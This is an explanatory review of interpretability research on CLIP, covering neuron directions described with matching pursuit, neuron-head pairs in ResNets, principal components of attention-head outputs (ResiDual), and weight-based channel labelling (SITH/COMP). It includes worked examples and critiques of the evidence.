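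One likely reason accuracy survives the loss of more than half of the variance is that the errors of different neurons partly cancel. If 50 neurons each contribute 1 unit towards "butterfly" and each approximation has an error of 1 unit in a random direction, the contributions add up to 50 but the errors only to about 7. Some of the missing variance may also lie in directions that don't affect the choice between ImageNet classes. The accuracy test therefore supports the approximation for a whole layer, but it doesn't show that one direction describes any particular neuron almost completely.

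### From a direction to a few words

The direction $r_n$ lies in the joint embedding space, so one can write it approximately as a weighted sum of text embeddings:

$$r_n\approx\sum_{j}\gamma_j\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j),$$

where only $m$ of the weights $\gamma_j$ are not zero. Finding the best $m$ words out of 30,000 would mean trying an enormous number of combinations. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks them one at a time instead.

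1. Start with the whole of $r_n$ as the remainder.
2. Choose the word whose embedding has the largest dot product with the remainder, ignoring the sign.
3. Recalculate the weights of all the words chosen so far, so that their sum comes as close as possible to $r_n$.
4. Subtract that sum from $r_n$ to get the new remainder, and repeat from step 2 until there are $m$ words.

TextSpan, by contrast, looks for descriptions of how a head's output varies over many images, while this method has a single vector to rebuild.

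Here is an invented example with a direction $r$ = (0.80, 0.48, 0.36) and three words.

| Word | Embedding | Dot product with $r$ | Dot product after removing "yacht" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Cabriolet | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Sailboat | (0.96, 0, −0.28) | 0.67 | −0.10 |

The method first picks "yacht" with a weight of 0.80, which leaves (0, 0.48, 0.36). "Sailboat" was nearly level with "cabriolet" before, but most of it overlaps with "yacht", so "cabriolet" is the next pick. The embedding of "cabriolet" also has a component along "yacht", so the recalculation in step 3 lowers the weight of "yacht":

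$$r\approx 0.66\times\text{yacht}+0.50\times\text{cabriolet}.$$

These two words account for 87% of the squared length of $r$. A third round would add "sailboat" and rebuild $r$ exactly, as 1.89 × yacht + 0.50 × cabriolet − 1.29 × sailboat. The negative weight misleadingly suggests that the neuron writes away from "sailboat", although $r$ and "sailboat" have a cosine similarity of 0.67. The method uses "sailboat" only to correct for what "yacht" left out. A negative weight in these lists therefore doesn't mean that the neuron opposes the concept, and one should check the cosine similarity as well.

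### What the word lists show

Gandelsman and colleagues used two kinds of candidate text: the most common English words, and about 28,000 descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes. The table shows some of the top entries for five neurons.

| Neuron | From the descriptions | From the common words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Falling snowflakes, extreme weather | Snowy, frost, closings, advent |
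| 391 | Wooden sled, wooden cutting board | Woodworking, cedar, heirloom |
| 2137 | Lime garnish, candies in glass containers | Refreshments, gelatin, sour |
| 2914 | Stretch limousine, pinstriped suit, a Bullmastiff's neck folds | Motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet |
| 2002 | Sustainable living, train yard, rescue equipment | Governance, gravel, conserve |

Some lists, such as the one for neuron 4, have an obvious theme, but others, such as the one for neuron 2002, don't. Even when the theme is clear, the signs of the weights can differ between lists. For neuron 974, photographs of races have a negative weight and a hammerhead shark a positive one in the list of descriptions, but in the list of common words, "runners" and "races" are positive and "dolphin" is negative. Racing and sea animals are at opposite ends in both lists. The signs are probably reversed because a principal component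 has no sign of its own, since $r$ and $-r$ describe the same line.

The researchers see the mixed lists as evidence that neurons are polysemantic. The lists are weak evidence, because the method returns a set number of words, here 128 per neuron. Even a direction for a single concept would get a long list if no word matched it exactly. The images are more convincing. Neuron 2914 has both boats and cars among its strongest images, and when the researchers extended the image sets from the top 10 to the top 50, more concepts appeared that were missing from the top four descriptions.

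If a polysemantic neuron writes nearly the same direction every time, it moves the embedding towards all of its concepts at once. For example, a picture of a cabriolet also moves the embedding towards "yacht" if it activates a neuron associated with both. Other neurons usually outweigh this effect, but CLIP can misclassify a picture that contains several things that share neurons with the wrong class. Gandelsman and colleagues generated such pictures for five pairs of classes, and CLIP misclassified between 5% and 23% of them. The rate was at most 1.3% when they used random neurons, and at most 6.3% with the other alternatives they tried. This is probably the best evidence that the word lists reflect how CLIP works, because they used the lists to predict mistakes on new images.

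They also tested lists of 4 to 128 entries by rebuilding each neuron's direction from its list alone, replacing all the neurons in a layer at once. Accuracy approached the original level with 128 entries. The ChatGPT descriptions worked better than single words in short lists, but the difference disappeared in longer ones.

However, rebuilding a direction from 128 entries is weak evidence that the words describe the neuron. ViT-B/32's joint space has 512 dimensions. Among 30,000 random vectors in such a space, the closest to any given direction would typically account for about 3% of its squared length. If every pick accounted for 3% of the remainder, 128 picks would leave only about 2% of the original squared length. Real text embeddings cluster together, so they may do worse than random vectors, but a long list could still rebuild most directions even if its words had nothing to do with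 the neuron. A pool of random vectors, like the one Gandelsman and colleagues used for attention heads in 2023, would have been a useful control.

### Outlining objects with neurons

A neuron in a vision transformer has an activation for every patch, so its activations form a coarse map of the image. To outline an object, Gandelsman and colleagues rank the neurons in layers 8 to 10 by $|\langle r_n,M_{\text{text}}(c)\rangle|$, where $c$ is the class name. They average the activation maps of the top 200 neurons, rescale the result from 0 to 1, and count everything above 0.5 as part of the object.

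On the ImageNet segmentation pictures, the neuron maps classified 78.1% of pixels correctly, with an mIoU of 59.0%. An earlier decomposition into heads and patches, by the same researchers, scored 76.5% and 58.1%. The earlier method tends to highlight the most distinctive part of an object, while the neuron maps cover more of it.

The 0.9-point lead in mIoU is small. The decomposition's score is 3.6 points higher here than in the 2023 work, so changes in the model or settings can matter more than the difference between the two methods. The raw attention weights, which don't depend on the class name, reach 49.8%, probably because most of these pictures have one prominent object. The result shows that the selected neurons respond in the right places, but a method could achieve much of the score without identifying which concept a neuron represents.

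### Neurons and heads in a ResNet

This approach doesn't carry over directly to CLIP's ResNets. They apply a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, after each addition to the residual stream, so one can't write the embedding as a sum over all layers. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* therefore covers only the last convolutional layer and the attention pooling that follows it. In RN50x16, that layer has 3,072 neurons (channels) and the pooling has 48 heads, which makes 147,456 neuron-head pairs. The contribution of neuron $n$ through head $h$ is

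$$r^{n,h}(I)=\Big(\sum_i a_i^h(I)\,z_i^n(I)\Big)\,W_{VO}^{n,h}.$$

Here $z_i^n$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$, including a learned position term. The head attends to that position with weight $a_i^h$, and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is the row of the head's matrix that belongs to the neuron.

The researchers collected these contributions for 1,000 ImageNet images. For each pair, they took the 50 largest contributions and used their first principal component as the pair's direction. They did the same for whole neurons, whose contributions are the sum over all 48 heads, and also tried keeping more components for these. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after replacing all the contributions with these approximations.

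| What replaced the contributions | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One component per neuron-head pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One component per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two components per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three components per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| Four components per neuron | 70.0% | – |

The result for pairs follows from the formula, although the paper presents it as an experimental finding. The sum in brackets is a single number, and the row of the matrix is the same for every image. All of a pair's contributions therefore lie on one line, and the principal component can only recover the direction of that row. One could read that direction from the weights without any images.

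A neuron's contributions combine 48 such lines. Suppose a neuron has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 2) in two heads. If one image gives these rows coefficients of 1 and 0.2, the neuron contributes (3, 0.4). If another image gives them 0.2 and 1, it contributes (0.6, 2). These vectors point in clearly different directions, so no single line fits both well. The neuron's contributions would lie on one line only if the two coefficients kept the same ratio across images, which would require both heads to attend to the neuron's activations in the same way.

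The results for whole neurons in ResNets appear to contradict those for vision transformers, where one direction per neuron was enough. The paper treats this as a difference between the two types of CLIP, but the ResNet test was also harder. In a ResNet, the neurons' contributions add up to the whole embedding, so the approximation replaced all of it. In the vision transformer, it replaced only the second-order effects of one layer. A fairer comparison would replace the effects of all layers in the vision transformer at once.

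### Do pairs separate concepts better?

CLIP relies mostly on a small share of its neuron-head pairs. Keeping a fixed 20% of them and mean-ablating the rest lowered accuracy by only about 5 points. Keeping the top 10% of pairs gave accuracy almost 38 points higher than keeping the top 10% of neurons with all their heads. Both tests kept the same number of pairs, which suggests that a neuron's contribution tends to pass through a few of its heads.

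Some neuron-head pairs also seem more specific than their neurons. Orthogonal matching pursuit describes butterfly neuron 624 with "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". Through head 21, this neuron contributes most to images of clothing with butterflies on it. Yet the pair's top words are "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies", none of which concerns clothing, and its direction is much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing".

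This fits the formula, in which the pair writes along the same line, close to "butterfly", whenever it contributes. The pair is specific to clothing because of its coefficient, which depends on where the neuron fires and where head 21 attends. The direction of a pair or neuron shows what it writes, but not which images make it do so, and both are needed to know which concept it represents.

To look for more such cases, the researchers picked six neurons at random from thirty with clear text descriptions. They asked ChatGPT to compare the top images of each neuron with those of its pairs, then inspected about five pairs per neuron themselves. They found pairs with narrower concepts for all six neurons, but the selection favours clear cases, so this doesn't show how common such pairs are.

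Many pairs are still polysemantic. To measure this, the researchers calculated how widely each unit's top ten images are scattered in CLIP's embedding space. They report far more pairs than neurons with tightly clustered images. But there are 48 times as many pairs, so we would expect this even if pairs' images were no more tightly clustered on average. The measure is also limited because the sample of 1,000 images has only about one for each of the 1,000 classes. Even a neuron that responded to only one class would usually have a mixed top ten.

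For segmentation, the paper ranks neuron-head pairs by how close their directions are to a class name. It multiplies each pair's neuron activation map by the head's heatmap for that class name, then adds up the results. On PASCAL Context, whose photographs contain several classes, this gave an mIoU of 26.2%, against 22.8% for MaskCLIP, an earlier method that also needs no training. Head maps alone scored 24.7%, which is more than half of the improvement over MaskCLIP, and neuron maps alone scored 16.5%. A method for CLIP's vision transformers reaches 40.1%.

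The best score also required 20,000 pairs per class, almost 14% of the total. With 100 pairs per class, the score fell to 20.0%. If a class were located in a few pairs, a short list should have been enough. The researchers suggest that better thresholds could help, and a short list may well identify an object without covering all of it.

Short lists did work for tracking how common yellow cars and convertibles were in different years. The researchers picked the five pairs closest to "yellow" and the five closest to "convertible", and measured how much they contributed to photographs of cars from each year. The average correlation between these contributions and the actual share of such cars was 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". This is good evidence for the labels of these ten pairs, but it covers only two concepts.

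### What the largest effects leave out

All these neuron directions come from the neurons' largest effects. CLIP ViT-B/32 was almost as accurate on ImageNet without the smaller effects, so ignoring them seems to lose little for that task. Oikarinen and Weng's results for an ImageNet ResNet-50 look very different. Even in its last stage, the 2% of images that most excite a channel accounted for only 13.59% of its total impact.

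The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Oikarinen and Weng counted every change in accuracy or loss, for better or worse. If removing a channel makes the prediction slightly better on 500 images and slightly worse on another 500, all 1,000 changes count towards its impact, even if the number of correct answers stays the same. Gandelsman and colleagues removed the small effects of thousands of neurons at once and measured only accuracy, where such changes can cancel out. The smaller effects may therefore influence CLIP's scores on many images without changing many of its ImageNet answers.

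A neuron's weaker activations may also involve other concepts. *CLIP-Dissect* checked two ResNets and found that labels fitted random images from a neuron's top 0.1% quite well, but that the top 1% and 5% contained quite different things. Colour labels continued to fit better than labels for complex concepts. Part of the reason is that the image collection contains few examples of each complex concept. If a neuron responds most to one dog breed, for example, the images ranked just below that breed's have to show something else. This would happen even if the neuron represented only one concept, so a mixed middle range doesn't prove polysemanticity.

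Images that activate a neuron moderately can be more useful for finding spurious cues than those that activate it most. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model that had learned a known bias, which was revealed by images in the middle range of activations but not by those with the highest. The middle range also contained mislabelled images and exceptions to the spurious pattern, and training on those exceptions made the model more accurate for groups that don't fit the pattern. Suppose a neuron responds most strongly to birds on water and moderately to water alone. Its largest effects would suggest that it detects waterbirds, and only the smaller ones would show that it responds to the background.

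One could test how much the selection matters by computing a neuron's first component separately for its top 2% of effects, the next 8%, and so on. If the components have cosine similarities close to 1, the neuron's effect has nearly the same direction whether it is large or small. If they differ, the top effects reveal only part of what the neuron does. Even if the directions match, one would still have to check which images produce the smaller effects. For a neuron-head pair, the directions can't differ, so only the images need checking.

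## Do a head's principal components explain its role?

In CLIP's vision transformers, one direction per neuron can replace the second-order effects of a whole layer with hardly any loss of accuracy. An attention head's output varies in more ways than a neuron's effect, so its first principal component may reveal less about the head. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Lorenzo Basile, Valentino Maiorca and colleagues computed the principal components of each head's outputs and compared the leading ones with the phrases TextSpan picks for the same head. They then adjusted the strength of the components to improve CLIP at particular tasks.

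### The spectrum of a head's outputs

The researchers ran 80,000 ImageNet pictures through five large vision transformers, each with 24 layers of 16 heads, and recorded every head's output. They used two methods to estimate how many dimensions these outputs take up.

The linear estimate is the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. This number is too high if the outputs lie on a curved surface. For example, points on a circle need two components, although one number, the angle, describes each point.

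The nonlinear estimate, called TwoNN, uses only the distances between neighbours. For each output, let $m$ be the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. If the points spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional surface at that scale, then for any $x\geq 1$

$$P(m>x)=x^{-d}.$$

For half of the points on a line, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest. In 20 dimensions, this happens for about one point in a million, so we can work out the dimension $d$ from the observed ratios of the two distances.

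The table shows averages over the heads in a layer. BLIP is another model trained on images and text, and the last row is for a vision transformer trained on labelled images.

| Model | Linear estimate, first → last layer | Nonlinear estimate, first layer → peak → last layer | First component's share of the variance, first → last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 42 → 60 | 23 → 31 → 20 | 39% → 9% |
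| OpenCLIP | 33 → 60 | 20 → 30 → 19 | 50% → 9% |
| BLIP | 12 → 50 | 14 → 25 → 15 | 66% → 14% |
| DINOv2 | 12 → 63 | 11 → 27 → 15 | 59% → 8% |
| ViT with labels | 15 → 62 | 13 → 34 → 24 | 56% → 11% |

It takes about 60 of a possible 64 principal components to explain 99% of the variance in the output of one of CLIP's late heads. By this linear estimate, the late heads' outputs are hardly low-dimensional, although the researchers describe head outputs that way. The first component explains 9% of the variance, well above the 1.6% that each would explain if all 64 were equal, but most of the variance lies in the other components.

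The nonlinear estimate is much lower, which the researchers take as evidence that the outputs of late heads lie on curved surfaces. Part of the gap may come from the estimator, because nearest-neighbour methods tend to underestimate the dimension when points are far apart, as even 80,000 points are in a 60-dimensional space. But from layer 14 of OpenCLIP to the last layer, the nonlinear estimate falls from 30 to 19 while the linear one barely changes, so the arrangement of the outputs probably does change. If the outputs do lie on curved surfaces, a few straight axes may describe them badly. For example, a head that placed the seasons around a circle would need two components together to represent season.

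The spectrum also depends on the pictures. These are the figures for OpenCLIP's last layer:

| Pictures | Linear estimate | Nonlinear estimate | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 60.2 | 19.1 | 9% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 59.8 | 19.0 | 9% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 56.0 | 18.4 | 21% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 56.4 | 20.0 | 23% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 55.9 | 10.7 | 21% |

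On the three narrower collections, the first component's share is more than twice as large. The heads' weights are the same, so the heads are no more specialised. The share is larger because the pictures differ from one another in fewer ways. A large first component is therefore not enough to show that a head has a single role.

### Comparison with TextSpan

The researchers prove that, apart from small modifications, TextSpan makes the same choices as simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, which rebuilds many vectors at once. Unlike matching pursuit, TextSpan also removes the overlap with earlier picks from the remaining phrases. This doesn't change a phrase's dot products with what remains of the outputs, because that remainder is already at right angles to every earlier pick.

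To find out whether TextSpan mostly describes a head's first component, the researchers took the 64 heads in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. For each head, they had TextSpan pick five phrases for the whole output. They also used ordinary matching pursuit to pick five phrases for the first component alone. The agreement between the two lists is

$$Z=\frac{|\mathrm{sim}-\mu|}{\sigma},$$

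where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between the lists, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarity between TextSpan's picks and the whole pool of phrases. They then repeated the test with the second component alone.

The table gives the scores for the eight heads whose TextSpan labels appeared earlier.

| Layer and head | Apparent property | First component | Second component |
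|---|---|---|---|
| 22, 8 | Letters | 4.93 | 1.84 |
| 21, 11 | Geographical location | 2.73 | 1.47 |
| 22, 1 | Shape | 2.24 | 2.16 |
| 23, 10 | Number | 2.09 | 2.90 |
| 22, 7 | Season | 1.99 | 1.61 |
| 21, 6 | Unclear | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| 22, 11 | Colour | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 23, 9 | Unclear | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The first component is enough to explain the letter head's role. TextSpan describes it as photos with the letters F, V, D, T and X, and matching pursuit as photos with F, P, T, X and B. The head's second component is less clear, because its descriptions include the letters G and J but also "A labyrinth" and Monument Valley.

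For the shape head, the two components score about the same, so its role probably involves both. The researchers' example of a poor match is head 8 of layer 20, which they label "scenery". Its first component scores 0.02 and its second 0.35. TextSpan's phrases for this head include the Galápagos Islands, Norway and "Evocative beauty", while the first component's list includes "Unspoiled beauty", Portugal and Cyprus. These lists seem too similar for a score of 0.02.

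TextSpan's list for the colour head is clear, but neither component matches it. Colour may need more than two components. Suppose, for example, that a head writes one of four vectors, one for each season, that the vectors are all the same distance from each other, and that the seasons are equally common. Once we subtract the mean, the vectors form the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The variance is then the same in all three dimensions, so each component explains a third of it, and any three orthogonal axes would do equally well. No single component represents the head's role, even though that role is clear. Letters may be different because pictures vary more in whether they contain writing at all than in which letter they show.

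Over all 64 heads, the published scores average 1.33 for the first component and 0.92 for the second. Only 14 heads score above 2 for the first component. In 25 heads the second component scores higher than the first, as in head 0 of layer 22 (0.96 and 3.73). For comparison, random draws from a normal distribution have an average absolute value of 0.80 standard deviations, and about 3 in 64 exceed 2. The first component therefore matches TextSpan more often than chance would suggest, but the match is clear in only a minority of heads.

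The score is rather crude. It ignores the sign of the difference, so two lists that are much *less* similar than average also get a high score. It also compares phrases rather than the directions they came from. All the letter phrases begin with the same words, which probably makes their embeddings similar whatever the letter. It would be more direct to measure how much of the first component lies in the span of TextSpan's five phrases.

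The researchers conclude that the first component captures nearly all of the role in some heads, while in others the role is spread over several components. The high scores support the claim about the first group, but the low scores are harder to interpret because a head with no coherent role would also score low.

### The same head on different datasets

If a head has a stable role, its output should vary along similar directions for different collections of pictures. The researchers therefore computed each head's components separately on ImageNet and on 13 other datasets, one of which contained only random pixels. Unlike ordinary comparisons between representations, comparing components doesn't require the datasets to contain the same pictures.

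Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be a head's components on two datasets, with weights $w_i$ and $w'_j$, such as their singular values. The method takes the pair of components with the highest cosine similarity, sets it aside, and repeats this with those that are left. The $r$-th pair gets the score

$$s_r=(u_{i_r}^{\top}v_{j_r})\,w_{i_r}w'_{j_r},$$

and the similarity between the two sets is

$$\mathrm{sim}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_r s_r^2}{\sum_r (w_r w'_r)^2}}.$$

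For example, suppose a head has components along colour and shape, with singular values 3 and 1 on one dataset and 1 and 3 on the other. The directions match perfectly, so both pairs score 3 × 1 = 3, but the similarity is only √(18/82) = 0.47 because the components have swapped importance. The printed formula also treats $v$ and $-v$ as opposites, although they are the same component, so an implementation should use the absolute value of the dot product.

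Heads in the first layers were almost identical on every dataset, and the similarity fell with depth. The datasets closest to ImageNet were SUN397 and those of textures, cars, and sketches of ImageNet classes, while MNIST and the random pixels were furthest from it. Dataset similarities had an average correlation of 0.97 between models, so this ordering depends little on the model.

In OpenCLIP's last layers, only a few heads per dataset stood out:

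- The seasons head (layer 22, head 7) stayed similar to its ImageNet version on SUN397, GTSRB and especially EuroSAT, which all contain scenery.
- The colour head (layer 22, head 11), whose list is mostly shades of grey, differed greatly between ImageNet and the greyscale sketches.
- The number head (layer 23, head 10) stood out on both MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. So did head 1 of the same layer, but it also stood out on random pixels, which suggests that it is less specific.

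The researchers describe some of these heads as highly activated on a dataset. The measure doesn't show how strongly a head is activated, because it compares only the directions and relative sizes of the variation. A head could write strongly along new directions and still score low.

They also say that the roles of specialised heads are surprisingly stable. The evidence for this is mixed, since the similarity is highest in the early layers, which extract simple patterns, and lowest in the late ones, where TextSpan finds the specialised heads. Some similarity is also built in, because a head's weights confine its output to the same 64 dimensions on every dataset, and most late heads use nearly all of them. The examples of seasons and numbers fit the heads' labels well, but they cover only a few of the 384 heads.

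### Choosing heads for a task

The researchers next tested whether CLIP already contains the information a task needs, mixed with other information. They kept the outputs of about 19 of OpenCLIP's heads (5%), set everything else in the final sum to zero, and had the model classify pictures from ten datasets as usual.

The full model's accuracy averaged 70%. Keeping only the heads whose output correlates best with the final embedding gave 71%, keeping those that performed best individually on labelled pictures gave 73%, and keeping random heads gave 33%. On MNIST, choosing heads by their individual performance raised accuracy from 54% to 85%. This suggests that the other parts of the model often reduce accuracy. But the researchers replaced the outputs of those parts with zeros instead of averages, so some of the change may come from removing constants rather than information about the pictures.

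Selecting heads separately does not account for how they work together. When the researchers instead trained one weight per head, all at the same time, the average rose to 84%.

### Reweighting the components

ResiDual, the method that gives the paper its name, does the same with components. For a unit's output $X$, with average $\mu$ and principal components as the rows of $\Phi$, it computes

$$\mathrm{RD}(X)=\Phi^{-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,\Phi\,(X-\mu).$$

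This expresses the output in terms of its components, multiplies each one by its own factor $\lambda_k$, and turns the result back into a vector. The new embedding is the sum of these vectors over all units. The averages and components come from ImageNet for every task. Training on labelled pictures changes only the factors, not CLIP's weights or the text embeddings of the class names.

Setting the factors to 1 for the leading components and 0 for the rest would be ordinary truncation. ResiDual can also strengthen a component with little variance and remove one with a lot.

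ViT-L/14 has about 43,000 factors, made up of 64 components for each of its 384 heads and 768 in the joint space for each of its 24 MLPs. A smaller version leaves out the MLPs and keeps only enough components per head to explain 90% of the variance. The table compares both versions with other ways of adapting OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 to the ten datasets.

| What is trained | Number of parameters | Average accuracy | Accuracy on SVHN |
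|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 70% | 41% |
| One factor per component of the final embedding | 768 | 84% | 64% |
| One weight per head | 384 | 84% | 70% |
| One factor per leading component of each head | 13,200 | 91% | 85% |
| One factor per component of every head and MLP | 43,000 | 92% | 86% |
| A linear map of the final embedding | 590,000 | 91% | 75% |

The researchers also fine-tuned the whole image encoder, which they regard as an upper limit. They report that the linear map comes close to this limit and that ResiDual performs about as well as the linear map or better. On cars with OpenAI's CLIP, however, ResiDual scored 86% and the linear map 89%.

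The largest advantage is on SVHN. If one head writes the digit along some direction and another head writes something irrelevant along the same direction, the final embedding contains only their sum. No linear map of the embedding can separate the two, but turning down the second head would. In his 2026 doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca interprets the SVHN result this way, arguing that specialised heads contain useful information that is lost when all the outputs are added together.

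The thesis repeats the main findings and conclusion, and emphasises that the smaller version matches the linear map with 45 times fewer parameters. It also describes the method as needing "no fine-tuning", which is true of CLIP's weights, but the factors still have to be trained on labelled pictures for each task.

These results are weaker evidence about what the components mean. The gain from 84% with one weight per head to 91% with one factor per component shows that it helps to treat parts of a head separately, but not that principal components are the right parts. Training the same number of factors on random orthogonal axes in each head's space could test that. If these worked as well, the benefit would come from having more adjustable parts. Some of the improvement over the original CLIP may also come from subtracting the averages, which the formula doesn't add back.

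The researchers conclude from the smaller version that heads and their first principal components are enough. But 13,200 factors across 384 heads is an average of about 34 of the 64 components available per head. That supports ignoring the last 10% of the variance for these ten tasks, but not describing a head by its first one or two components.

### When variance misleads

The variance a concept adds to a head's output depends on how strongly the head responds to the concept and how often the concept occurs. Suppose a head's output shifts by 5 units whenever a picture contains a clock, and 1% of pictures contain one. Clocks then contribute a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 25 ≈ 0.25. If brightness shifts the output by about 1 unit from picture to picture, it contributes a variance of 1 and becomes the first component, even though the head's strong response to clocks would matter to someone studying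 where CLIP represents them. In a collection where half the pictures contain clocks, their variance would be 6.25 and they would become the first component instead.

A concept that corresponds to one component in ImageNet might therefore correspond to a different one, or to none of the leading ones, in another dataset. ResiDual always uses the components from ImageNet, so if a task depends on a distinction that rarely occurs there, the relevant direction may be divided among many components, and rescaling each of them can't isolate it exactly.

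*Head Pursuit*, a later paper by Basile and colleagues, scores a head by how much of its variance a list of words explains together. A colour or seasons head could therefore score highly even if no single component matched its role. The clock head would still score low on ordinary pictures, so one would have to measure it on a collection with enough clocks.

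## Can concepts be read from CLIP's weights alone?

Because the principal components of a head's outputs depend on the pictures, Gentile and colleagues look for concepts in the head's weights, which are the same for every picture. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), splits a head's value-output matrix into separate channels and describes each channel with a few phrases. They applied it mainly to the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, which have 64 heads with 64 channels each, or 4,096 channels in total.

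### From a weight matrix to channels

A head multiplies each token by a value matrix $W_V$, which turns 1,024 numbers into 64, and then by an output matrix $W_O$, which turns the 64 back into 1,024. The product $W_{VO}=W_VW_O$ is the value-output matrix.

The tokens first go through layer normalisation. This subtracts each token's own mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies every coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Gentile and colleagues fold most of this into the matrix:

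1. Multiply each row of $W_V$ by the learned weight for that coordinate.
2. Subtract the mean from each column of $W_V$, so that a token's mean has no effect.
3. Subtract the mean from each row of $W_O$, because later normalisation steps would remove that part of the output anyway.

The bias only adds a constant to the head's output, and dividing by the standard deviation changes a token's length but not its direction. Neither enters the decomposition, which is

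$$W_{VO}=U\Sigma V^{\top}=\sum_{j}\sigma_j\,u_jv_j^{\top}.$$

For a token $x$, written as a row, the head's output before attention is then

$$xW_{VO}=\sum_j\sigma_j\,(x\cdot u_j)\,v_j^{\top}.$$

In each term, the left singular vector $u_j$ is the direction the head reads from its input $x$, the right singular vector $v_j$ is the direction it writes, and the singular value $\sigma_j$ is the factor by which it scales the signal. If $x\cdot u_j=2$ and $\sigma_j=3$, the head writes 6 units along $v_j$.

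### What a head could transmit and what it does transmit

A large singular value means that a head would respond strongly to a certain input, whether or not that input ever occurs. Take a head with two inputs, $x_1$ for the amount of writing in a patch and $x_2$ for its redness, and the matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output is $(x_2,\,4x_1)$, so the writing channel has a singular value of 4 and the redness channel has one of 1. By squared singular values, writing accounts for 94% of the head's strength. Suppose the pictures are nature photographs, in which writing has a standard deviation of 0.1 and redness has one of 2. Writing contributes a variance of 0.16 to the outputs and redness contributes 4, so the first principal component is redness, with 96% of the variance. If writing instead had a standard deviation of 1, as it might in a collection of posters, it would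 account for 80% of the variance.

In general, the variance of the outputs along $v_j$ is

$$\sigma_j^2\,u_j^{\top}C\,u_j,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the head's inputs, averaged over tokens with the attention weights. Singular values and output variances give the same order if the inputs vary equally in all directions, which is unlikely. The directions can differ too. If writing and redness tended to occur together, the first component of the outputs would be a mixture of the two channels.

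*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a study of language models, combines weights with activations. It warns that comparing the raw matrices of two heads can be misleading because a network does not use every subspace equally. It therefore scales each head's matrix along the principal components of the activations by their singular values. *SVD-Attention* (2026) raises the similar question of whether real inputs use all the singular directions of the matrix that determines where a head attends.

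CLIP's weights can reveal a channel for clocks even if the pictures being studied contain hardly any clocks. But the weights alone can't show whether CLIP uses the channel, or whether the attention head ever attends to a clock.

A channel also might not correspond to one concept. Singular vectors must be orthogonal, as principal components must, and they are not unique if two singular values are equal. A head that passes on "red" and "green" with equal strength could also be split into "red plus green" and "red minus green". Some evidence suggests that training favours the simpler split. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) describes a toy model in which a single pair of features affected attention through many singular vectors early in training, but mainly through one later on. This supports SITH only indirectly, because it concerns where a head attends rather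 than what it writes.

### Describing a channel with COMP

To label a writing direction $v_j$, Gentile and colleagues first map it into the joint embedding space with CLIP's final normalisation and projection. This treats $v_j$ as the whole class token, although the head only adds it to that token. They then subtract the mean image embedding from the mapped direction and the mean text embedding from each candidate phrase's embedding, because CLIP's image and text embeddings otherwise lie in separate regions of the space.

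The obvious label would be the nearest phrase. But if a channel writes "a red apple" and the list contains only "red" and "apple", either word alone would be incomplete. Their algorithm, COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), therefore combines several phrases. It works like the matching pursuit used for single neurons, but it allows no negative weights and, after the first phrase, picks each new phrase $t$ by the score

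$$\mathrm{score}(t)=\langle r,t\rangle+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\langle t,s\rangle$$

$S$ is the set of phrases chosen so far, and $r$ is the part of the vector they don't explain. The first term favors phrases that explain more of $r$. The second, the coherence term, favors phrases that are similar, on average, to those already chosen. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary non-negative matching pursuit.

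In this invented example, the algorithm has already chosen "red".

| Candidate | Match with the remainder | Similarity to "red" | Score, λ = 0.2 | Score, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimson | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Telephone | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

"Telephone" explains more of what is left, and the method selects it at λ = 0.2. It selects "crimson" at λ = 0.3, the value Gentile and colleagues use for their examples. TextSpan, by contrast, tends to leave near-synonyms off its lists.

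### Interpretability and fidelity

Gentile and colleagues score the descriptions for interpretability and fidelity. For interpretability, the language model GPT-5-mini rates how well the phrases fit together on a scale from 1 to 5. For fidelity, they rebuild the singular vector from the phrases, map it back to the residual stream and compute its cosine similarity with the original.

Listing the nearest phrases gave coherent descriptions but low fidelity, which hardly improved with longer lists. Ordinary non-negative matching pursuit gave high fidelity but often chose unrelated phrases, even in lists of five. COMP fell between the two, and Gentile and colleagues consider it the best balance of coherence and fidelity.

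The interpretability score is weak evidence that each channel has a single meaning, because COMP selects phrases for their similarity to one another. In the example, a channel that writes both "red" and "telephone" gets a list of reds at λ = 0.3. That list would be rated highly even though it omits half of what the channel does. Ordinary matching pursuit doesn't favor similar phrases, and its lists are mixed. This may be because many channels are polysemantic, or because matching pursuit adds phrases to correct for earlier ones.

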